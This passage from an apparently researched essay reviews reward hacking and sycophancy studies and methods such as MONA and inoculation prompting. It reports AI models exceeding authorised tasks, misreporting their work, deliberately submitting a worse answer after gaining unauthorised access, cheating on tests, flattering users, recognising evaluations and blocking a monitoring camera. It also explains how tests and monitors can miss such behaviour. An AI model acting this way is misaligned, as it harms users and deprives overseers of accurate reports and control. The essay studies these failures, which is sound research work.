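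Training on coding tasks with exploitable tests had a similar effect. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible problems rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the models with a constitution also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other tasks did not reduce the cheating.

However, the constitution still had an effect after training. On short written tasks unlike the coding problems, the models with a constitution cheated less than the original model after the same training. Their reasoning also still treated the rules as if they mattered. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, it included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is only a small weapon. The original model's reasoning included such an argument before 34 percent of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification at all.

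The result looks more like a collection of local dispositions than a single aim, because training changed what the models did in some situations and left their behaviour in others partly intact. For the same reason, a model's account of its principles may not predict much of what it will do. The experiment isn't a full test of Turner's argument about agents that protect their values, because the models were small and the setup gave them no way to foresee how training would change them.

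### Grader awareness that models don't mention

If written reasoning is unreliable, developers can look for signs of an aim inside the network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. Anthropic judged that this affected behaviour only modestly but was a trend worth watching. Anthropic's monitor also detected the unspoken awareness of grading mentioned earlier.

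A model's awareness that it is being graded doesn't show that it is pursuing reward. A student can know that her essay will be marked and still write what she believes. Researchers can show that the awareness affects the model's behaviour only by changing what the model believes about grading and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

According to the summary in Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of Claude Fable 5 and found that the model represented environments differently depending on whether they were easy to cheat in. The difference grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is causal evidence that representing the grader helped the model score well. Interfering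 with a network can also impair it in general, so lower reward alone would be weaker evidence than a specific change in behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. If it wanted only the highest score on that task, it would have submitted the perfect answer, unless it expected to lose the score when somebody noticed. It may have wanted to avoid getting caught for some further reason, or it may have been imitating how people behave when they cheat, and a single transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

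## Choosing which finished model to release

A laboratory often finishes development with several models it could release, each better than the others at some tasks. It picks one using trials with users, public rankings and safety tests. The choice can go wrong because the model with the best score may have got it through behaviour the laboratory doesn't want.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

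On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company trained the update and why it decided to release it.

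OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

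An invented example shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose a correction scores 0.3 higher than an agreeing answer on the existing signals but 0.5 lower on user ratings. A model that starts by agreeing 20 percent of the time, trained on the existing signals alone at selection strength b = 4, ends up agreeing 7 percent of the time. If the developer adds the user ratings at full weight, agreement has a net advantage of 0.2, and the model ends up agreeing 36 percent of the time, even though the existing signals still favour correction as much as before.

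Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions and ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares its results with those of the old one. Both tests gave good results. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had tested well. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

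The A/B test was weak evidence because it partly measured what the model had trained on. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would also do well in the test. A brief trial may also miss delayed harm, since someone may enjoy flattery at first and only later regret a decision it encouraged. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

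OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

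OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistake within a week of the withdrawal, and didn't separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes. The account is better evidence about the release decision than about the effect of the ratings, since OpenAI had nothing to gain from admitting that it had overridden its testers' doubts.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Public rankings can also influence which model a laboratory releases. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the site let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the scores they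 chose. Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the model with the highest of many measured scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a company submits 20 equally good models, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the winning score is about 19 points too high on average. Most of this error comes from the first few submissions. The winning score is too high by an average of about 6 points with two models, 12 with five, and 20 with 27.

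On the usual rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 19-point lead corresponds to winning about 53 percent of contests. That difference in quality would be hard to notice, but it can matter a lot in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are 95 percent intervals, the standard deviation of the error is about 10 points, and two identical models will differ by about 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable.

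When the variants really differ, private testing can also find a better model. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap could be partly real and partly luck. The site could remove the luck by discarding the private votes and scoring the chosen model again on new ones, since only a real advantage would carry over.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. The limit alone would not be enough, because a company that tested three equally good models and hid the two lower scores would still gain an average of about 8 undeserved points in the example above. Their simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants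 in another.

Private testing also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The added data helped much less on other tasks. A company can therefore use the site both to choose between finished models and to train new ones to do well there. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking and had complained about how rarely the site showed its model to voters, but the statistical effect of choosing the best score doesn't depend on their data.

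### Competing for customers, voters and attention

A company also has a reason to keep whichever version of a model sells best. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the effects of training models on an audience's choices. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between them.

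One method trained the model to produce the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new items and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table gives results for the second method.

| Task and model | Wins against the original model | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
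|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harmful content became more common in five of these six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, another model raised the reported death toll from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts.

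The absolute changes are much smaller than the headline figures. El and Zou report a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Their summary also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results the gain came from the first training method and the rise from the second. With the first method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 percent.

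Deception also can't explain most of the success. The second method raised Llama's share of sales by about 6 percentage points and its rate of misrepresentation by only 0.3. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a sure loss into a sale, those pitches would account for about a twentieth of the gain. Qwen's misrepresentation rose while its sales hardly increased, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its audience grew. El and Zou's results therefore support only the weaker conclusion that training on an audience's choices often makes dishonest content somewhat more common as a side effect.

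The simulated audience also couldn't penalise dishonesty, because it saw only the competing messages and never the product or the news article. A real customer can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, and may avoid the seller afterwards. El and Zou showed some of Llama's product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the gain in appeal carries over to human readers, but it doesn't show whether people reward misrepresentation or would still buy after discovering it.

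### Rejecting a model on safety tests

A laboratory can also refuse to release a model that would probably sell well. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for complex tasks with little human supervision, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because of the results of its own safety tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

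Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made progress on the model's "laziness", its tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult, and had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence may be hard to separate from that risk, because a model that keeps working past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. A laboratory that chose models only by how many tasks they finished would tend to favour such a model.

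In April 2025, OpenAI let good results with users outweigh its testers' doubts. This time, it held a model back partly because of inaccurate reports to users. However, OpenAI chose the tests and decided what counted as passing, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, during what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as a fierce contest with Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because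 of how it reported on its work, so a model evidently doesn't have to improve in every such respect to be released. The results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 was more honest than GPT-6.1.

### Filtering with a test and training on it

The strength of a passed safety test as evidence depends on whether the laboratory used the test only to reject models or also to change them. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate models, of which 10 percent are bad, and a test that passes 20 percent of bad models and 95 percent of good ones. Then 20 of the 100 bad models and 855 of the 900 good ones pass, so about 2.3 percent of the 875 models that pass are bad.

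The result depends heavily on the share of candidates that were bad to begin with. If 90 percent were bad, 180 bad models and 95 good ones would pass, so about 65 percent of the models that passed would be bad. A test that favours the wrong trait increases the share of models with that trait. For example, if 10 percent of candidates were sycophantic and the rest candid, an A/B test that passed 95 percent of the sycophantic models and 80 percent of the candid ones would raise the sycophantic share to about 12 percent.

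The calculation also assumes that the laboratory treats each candidate separately and accepts that some batches may contain no good model. Real candidates often share training data and graders, so they are likely to share faults. Suppose a laboratory tests ten checkpoints from a bad training run, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 89 percent, so a laboratory that keeps testing until one passes will probably release a bad model. Similarly, a company that submits enough models to a leaderboard will probably get a flattering score.

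If the laboratory instead trains each failed model until it passes, the 2.3 percent figure no longer applies. Training reinforces any change to the parameters that raises the score, and a bad model may need only a small change to recognise the test and behave well during it. In the first example, 80 bad models and 45 good ones fail. If further training makes them all pass without making any bad model good, 100 of the 1,000 passing models are bad, and the laboratory can't use the test results to tell which ones.

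Training on the test can also help, because it may fix the fault that the test detected. To match the filter in the first example, training would have to repair about 77 of the 80 bad models that failed. When 90 percent of the candidates are bad, it would have to repair only about a third of the bad models that failed, because the filter leaves so many bad models among those that pass. Training also avoids discarding models, which matters when each one is expensive to make. A laboratory with few good candidates may therefore do better by training on a test, provided the training changes more than the model's behaviour on that test.

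Laboratories usually do something between the two. When a model fails, its developers look for the cause and change the data or the grader before they train the next one. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to changes that ranged from its pretraining data to its grading during reinforcement learning, and reported the results on new alignment tests. This doesn't mean that it trained the model on those tests. Even without such training, developers learn less from a pass the more often they adjust their methods in response to the same test. The effect is slower than with direct training, because a pass or fail gives developers one piece of information about a whole model, while gradient training uses every scored answer to update the model.

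A second test that the developers have not trained on can restore some of the lost information. In the first example, adding an independent test with the same pass rates would reduce the share of bad models among those that pass from 2.3 to about 0.5 percent. If the same bad models pass both tests, the second adds almost nothing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a series of reviews that a model must now pass after training, first before employees can use it and then before public release. How much each review adds depends on whether it can catch bad models that passed the earlier ones.

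A model that recognises tests can weaken all of these checks even if nobody has trained it on them. Laboratories can estimate how often bad models pass a test by deliberately making some and testing them, but the estimate won't hold for a new model that is better at noticing the test. If the pass rate for bad models rose from 20 to 80 percent in the first example, the share of bad models among those that pass would rise from 2.3 to about 8.6 percent, but the laboratory would see only that a few more of its models were passing.

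## Changing the signal to change what is learned

A laboratory that rejects a bad model still has to train a better one. It can optimise less, which limits the damage from a flawed score, or reward a measurable goal less strongly so that the model neglects other goals less. Both remedies give up some of the benefits of training, so researchers have looked for ways to change the signal itself. They have changed what the score measures, what an overseer approves and what they tell the model in the training prompt, and they have kept some measures out of training.

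### Splitting the score

If raters equally like an answer that follows the evidence and one that follows the user, a single approval score can't favour the first. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) replaces that score with a sum of five parts, in order to separate two failures. A model may abandon a correct answer because someone in authority disagrees, or it may ignore the evidence it has been given. A stubborn model avoids the first failure but not the second.

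The training data covered 800 questions in mathematics, physics, politics and general opinion. Each question came with two short passages of evidence supporting opposite answers. On universal basic income, for example, one passage described a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working, and the other cited research finding that such schemes reduce the labour supply. The model first answered with each passage and no pressure from a user, which gave two reference answers. It then answered again with each passage after a user had argued for basic income, speaking as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. The user took the same side whichever passage the model had, so in half the cases the model had to contradict the user to follow the evidence.

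A separate language model estimated whether one text implied or contradicted another, and the reward used these estimates:

- Pressure resistance rewards an answer for not contradicting the reference answer for the same passage.
- Context fidelity rewards it for following from that reference answer.
- Position consistency applies only when the passage opposes the user. It rewards taking the side of the evidence, so a vague answer earns little.
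- The agreement penalty subtracts points for hedging and for matching the user's opinion.
- Factual correctness adds a further reward in mathematics and physics.

Shapira and colleagues' penalty for sycophancy requires a way to detect false beliefs, but this reward doesn't, because it compares the model's behaviour under pressure with its behaviour when nobody is pressing it. It therefore can't correct a mistake that the model makes even without pressure.

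To find out what each part contributed, Mohsin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with one part removed at a time. The table shows the measure that changed most with each removal.

| Part removed | Measure | With all five parts | Without this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Shift between answers under low and high pressure (lower is better) | 0.031 | 0.155 |
| Context fidelity | Match with the reference answer (higher is better) | 0.182 | 0.093 |
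| Position consistency | Difference between answers given opposite evidence (higher is better) | 0.421 | 0.243 |
| Agreement penalty | Hedging and agreement with the user (lower is better) | 0 | 0.287 |
| Factual correctness | Match with the reference answer (higher is better) | 0.182 | 0.152 |

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the parts of the reward control separate behaviours. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because its measures use much the same calculations as the reward and the same scoring model. Factual correctness also has the same formula as context fidelity, so on mathematics and physics it only gives context fidelity more weight. The paper defines the match measure in two incompatible ways. In a check with planted answers, a fully sycophantic set scored 0.75 on this measure and a fully resistant set scored 0.001, but the main results treat a higher score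 as better.

Results on SycophancyEval, an existing set of tests that the reward did not use, are more convincing. In one test, the user suggests a wrong answer to a question, a kind of pressure absent from training. The reward reduced sycophancy on this test by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 71.5 to 55.0 percent, so the model still gave way more than half the time. The models rarely changed their answers when a user asked if they were sure, and training reduced those rates by at most about 4 points.

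The improvement did not extend to everything people call sycophancy. On another benchmark, the models that had learned to resist claims of authority were no better at questioning a mistaken assumption in a user's framing of a problem, or at challenging a user's moral position.

In an early run, the new score also caused the model's answers to shrink to brief, noncommittal statements. These all scored about the same, so group relative policy optimization had nothing to learn from. Mohsin and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward to answers under 60 words and keeping a strong KL penalty.

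### Approving each step in advance

In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action that their overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, instead of the action that best achieves some goal. Such an agent has no reason to carry out an effective plan that the overseer would reject.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for whatever reward follows it:

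credit for a step = reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA instead uses

credit for a step = reward now + the overseer's approval,

where approval is a forecast of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn to work towards distant results, because an overseer approves of steps that seem to lead there. But training no longer reinforces a step for later rewards that the overseer didn't foresee.

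One of their experiments gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a programming problem to solve in two steps. The model first wrote tests for the program, and another language model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. It could therefore do well by writing correct but trivial tests, such as ten tests that all expect the same output.

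Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the program then passes 60 percent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 1.5 and the trivial ones with 1.9. At selection strength b = 4, this difference multiplies the odds of writing trivial tests by about 5. MONA credits both kinds with 0.9, so the odds don't change. If the overseer also valued coverage, MONA would favour thorough tests. But if trivial tests were easier to get right and scored 1.0, MONA would favour them too, because the fault would then be in the single-step score.

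In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that passed them but failed a separate set of good tests. MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests, although both methods had the same scores available. Models trained by either method sometimes tried the trivial approach, but only ordinary training made it common. The setting was somewhat artificial, because Gemini already programmed well and the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions to leave room for improvement. They thought this might affect learning in subtle ways.

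How well MONA works depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues varied the accuracy of the overseer's forecasts in a grid game where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each move costs 0.01. The agent can get both boxes in by first pushing one in front of the camera, which increases its total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. When the forecasts were accurate, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task as intended. When they were noisy, the agent had to plan further ahead itself to finish the task, and an agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. Even with very noisy forecasts, some intermediate planning distance gave good results, but a developer without a reliable measure of success might struggle to find it.

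The overseer's approval also has to be based on a forecast, not on observed outcomes. In another experiment, an agent summarised loan applications before making decisions that were supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. MONA prevented nationality from influencing the decisions, but the influence returned when the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model completed the task. An overseer who delegates the forecast to a prediction market could have the same problem, since traders would bet on whatever raised the measured reward, including a hack.

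MONA's main drawback is that it can't teach strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Go has a perfectly specified score, so giving up such moves would have gained little. Giving up surprising strategies is more attractive when the measure of success is poor and those strategies could do serious harm. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

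MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to win approval by persuasion, as Prendergast's yes-man does. And it can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers. Developers would have to keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge well.

### Permitting the hack during training

Ozer and Nti stopped models from cheating by telling them that the specification took priority over the tests. Inoculation prompting does nearly the opposite. The developer asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, then leaves the request out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to cheat when asked, rather than to cheat in general.

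Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained Qwen 2 7B, a small Alibaba model, on programs that passed the one visible test by returning a stored value. Some training prompts said that the code should work only on that test. When later given ordinary prompts, models trained with these instructions wrote more correct programs and cheated less than models trained without them. With two of the four instructions tried, the model even wrote more correct programs than before training, although every training example was a cheat, presumably because it had learned to write valid code and follow the required format. Training the model normally and then instructing it to write a general solution worked less well.

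A calculation shows why asking for the behaviour might help. Suppose a single number in the model sets the log-odds of cheating. Training on a cheating answer raises that number by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model would have cheated. If p is 1 percent under an ordinary prompt, 1 − p is 0.99. If an instruction to cheat raises p to 90 percent, 1 − p is only 0.10, because the instruction already accounts for most of the behaviour.

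In line with this, the instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, Qwen 2 didn't cheat under any of the instructions before training, yet the method still worked. The model may still have learned to cheat during training, but with the instruction as a cue for it.

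The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, but it was sensitive to wording. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct prevented sycophancy about arithmetic much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Developers also have to know what behaviour to ask for, so the method can't protect against a hack that nobody has noticed. In two of the six models tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

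### When the bad behaviour comes back

Another paper from the same month, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025), found that inoculated models had still learned the unwanted trait, though they rarely showed it by default. The researchers tested models trained to write insecure code without being asked. Such training can also make a model give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Inoculation suppressed this, but telling the model that it was evil brought the misalignment back, as did telling it that it wrote insecure code, to some extent.

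More innocent prompts can have the same effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model behaved well without an opening instruction, but gave misaligned answers when given some harmless ones, such as an instruction to be truthful. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this.

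In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data. When asked its name in the format of those examples, a model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time. The inoculated models were trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They gave the name nearly every time when that instruction was present and almost never when it was absent. Many also gave it when told never to adopt unexpected characters, so the models had apparently linked the behaviour to the form of the instruction more than to its meaning. These rates aren't typical of the method, since a differently worded inoculation suppressed the name in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

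Reinforcement learning may be less vulnerable, because the model trains on its own answers and often writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues approximated both conditions in models they trained to give false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers, it gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 11.6 percent of the time under the exact training instruction, compared with 21.6 percent when it trained on another model's answers. Harmless or opposite versions of the instruction no longer had any effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Empty reasoning sections produced most of the same drop, so the format may explain part of it.

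These results help explain why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where Dubiński and colleagues put the reduction in wider misalignment at 75 to 90 percent. But the tests did not repeat the training instruction, so they couldn't show how much misalignment that instruction might still trigger. The model also still cheated in its coding tasks. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues that found inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

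Researchers are now trying to predict and narrow the triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were better at reviving the behaviour if they produced internal activity similar to that produced by the training instruction. Similarity in internal activity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples under neutral, unrelated and opposite instructions, which should teach the model that only the real inoculation prompt goes with the bad behaviour. Inventing a new word for the instruction does not solve the problem by itself. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented quarantine marker, but telling the model it was in quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode was enough to increase misalignment.

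Some instructions may also be too weak to inoculate. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring out harmful behaviour often failed to do so, possibly because the original model refused.

### Describing the evaluator

Inoculation prompting uses training prompts that permit the behaviour the score rewards. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead describe the evaluator in each training prompt, so that the model can learn how its score depends on the evaluator. When the model is later used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training.

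In their main test, a user proposed an answer to the sum of two one-digit numbers, and the model had to say whether it was correct. A label in the prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, which determined a number s between 0 and 1.5. The reward was as follows.

| Model's verdict | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the larger of 1 and s | s |
| Incorrect | 0 | 1 |

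When the user is wrong, agreeing earns more reward than correcting them if s is above 1 (a label of about 67 percent). Training used labels from 33 to 100 percent, so s averaged 1. Without labels, agreeing and correcting earned the same reward on average. With labels, a model could earn more by correcting the user when the evaluator was strict and agreeing when it was suggestible.

Harris and colleagues then ran the models with a label of 0 percent. Qwen2.5-7B trained with accurate labels wrongly accepted the user's answer in 21.6 percent of cases on average, compared with 47.9 percent after training without labels and 47.6 percent with shuffled labels. The original model's rate was 47.4 percent, and its accuracy was 52.6 percent. These sum to 100, so the rates are probably shares of all the problems, and the user's answer was wrong in half of those. The original model would then have accepted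 nearly every wrong answer, and the models trained with accurate labels a little under half of them.

Six of the nine training runs behind the average learned to use the label, and three remained as sycophantic as before. If those three stayed at about 47 percent, the other six averaged about 9 percent. Developers could discard the failed runs in a task this simple, where they know every answer, but this would be harder when they can't check the model's work.

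The stricter label also required little new behaviour, because about half of the training labels already rewarded correcting the user. The model only had to keep doing so as the percentage fell further. The result doesn't show that a model would behave well under an evaluator who notices faults that every evaluator in training missed.

Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted writing, labelled with one of four progressive or conservative viewpoints, and then asked for writing under an "unbiased" label. The model treated opposing sides evenly in 64.8 percent of cases, compared with 49.8 percent after training without labels. The original model did so in 82.0 percent of cases with the same "unbiased" instruction, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handedness caused by the slanted data. A language model graded the responses, and a related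 model had written the training examples, which may have influenced the scores.

### Keeping measures out of training

Farquhar and colleagues could tell that ordinary training had produced worse programs only because they had kept some good tests out of the reward. Judged by the measured reward alone, the model with trivial tests looked better. Adding the good tests to the reward would have made them weaker evidence, as happens with any safety test a developer trains on.

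Penalising only the misconduct that a monitor can detect may likewise favour misconduct that it can't. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They advise against such training wherever even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

A measure can influence the result without being part of the reward. In their arithmetic experiment, Harris and colleagues tested the model every 50 steps under a label of about 17 percent and chose a checkpoint based on the results. No training prompt contained a label that low, but this selection method favoured checkpoints that behaved well under strict labels. The final figures therefore reflect both training and checkpoint selection.

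Held-out tests also have to cover the situations in which a model misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, the rate was 25 percent. In a model trained only on insecure code, further training on 10,000 helpful conversations greatly reduced the problem, but the rate under the template was still 0.41 percent. A test made up only of ordinary questions would have missed nearly all of this, even if it had been carefully kept out of training. Developers need to test formats and subjects that resemble the training data while keeping the test's questions and scores out of training. Choosing those formats and subjects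 is hard if they don't know which data were bad.

### Which aims the remedies could rule out

A score split into five parts can remove a local habit, such as deferring to anyone with a title, by penalising it. It does little against an agent that seeks reward, or one that wants a high score for some further purpose, because either would learn what each part rewards and produce it.

MONA limits what an agent can learn from reward more than it limits what the agent wants. An agent that seeks reward for its own sake will try to please the overseer at each step, but training won't have taught it to sacrifice approval now for a larger reward later. MONA protects less against an agent that seeks reward as a means to a long-term goal, because the agent may have got that goal from pretraining text. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's character could lead it to pursue hacks that its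 reinforcement learning never encouraged.

Inoculation prompting can make the intended aim easier to keep. When a faulty test rewards cheating, a model that aims to do what the developer intends scores lower under an ordinary prompt than one that cheats, so training works against the intended aim. If the prompt permits cheating, a model with the intended aim can cheat too and earn the same score. But a model that aims only for a high score can also earn it, so inoculation gives the intended aim no advantage over reward-seeking.

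Evaluation-Conditioned Training penalises a fixed habit of agreement, because behaviour that changes with the label earns more reward. It instead teaches something close to reward-seeking, since the model learns to work out what its evaluator rewards and act on it. Højmark and colleagues' method might well detect this change. A strict label would produce good behaviour from such a model only while the model believed it. If other evidence suggested a more lenient grader, the model might do what that grader would reward. Harris and colleagues recognise that models may discount implausible labels. They expect models to take the labels seriously to some extent, but say they are uncertain.

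Held-out measures help detect the aims that training favours, but do not change those aims. New cases can expose a local habit if they differ enough from the training tasks, but they expose a reward-seeker only if the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. An agent that seeks reward as a means to another goal is even harder to detect, because it has a reason to behave well on any measure it expects to affect its release.
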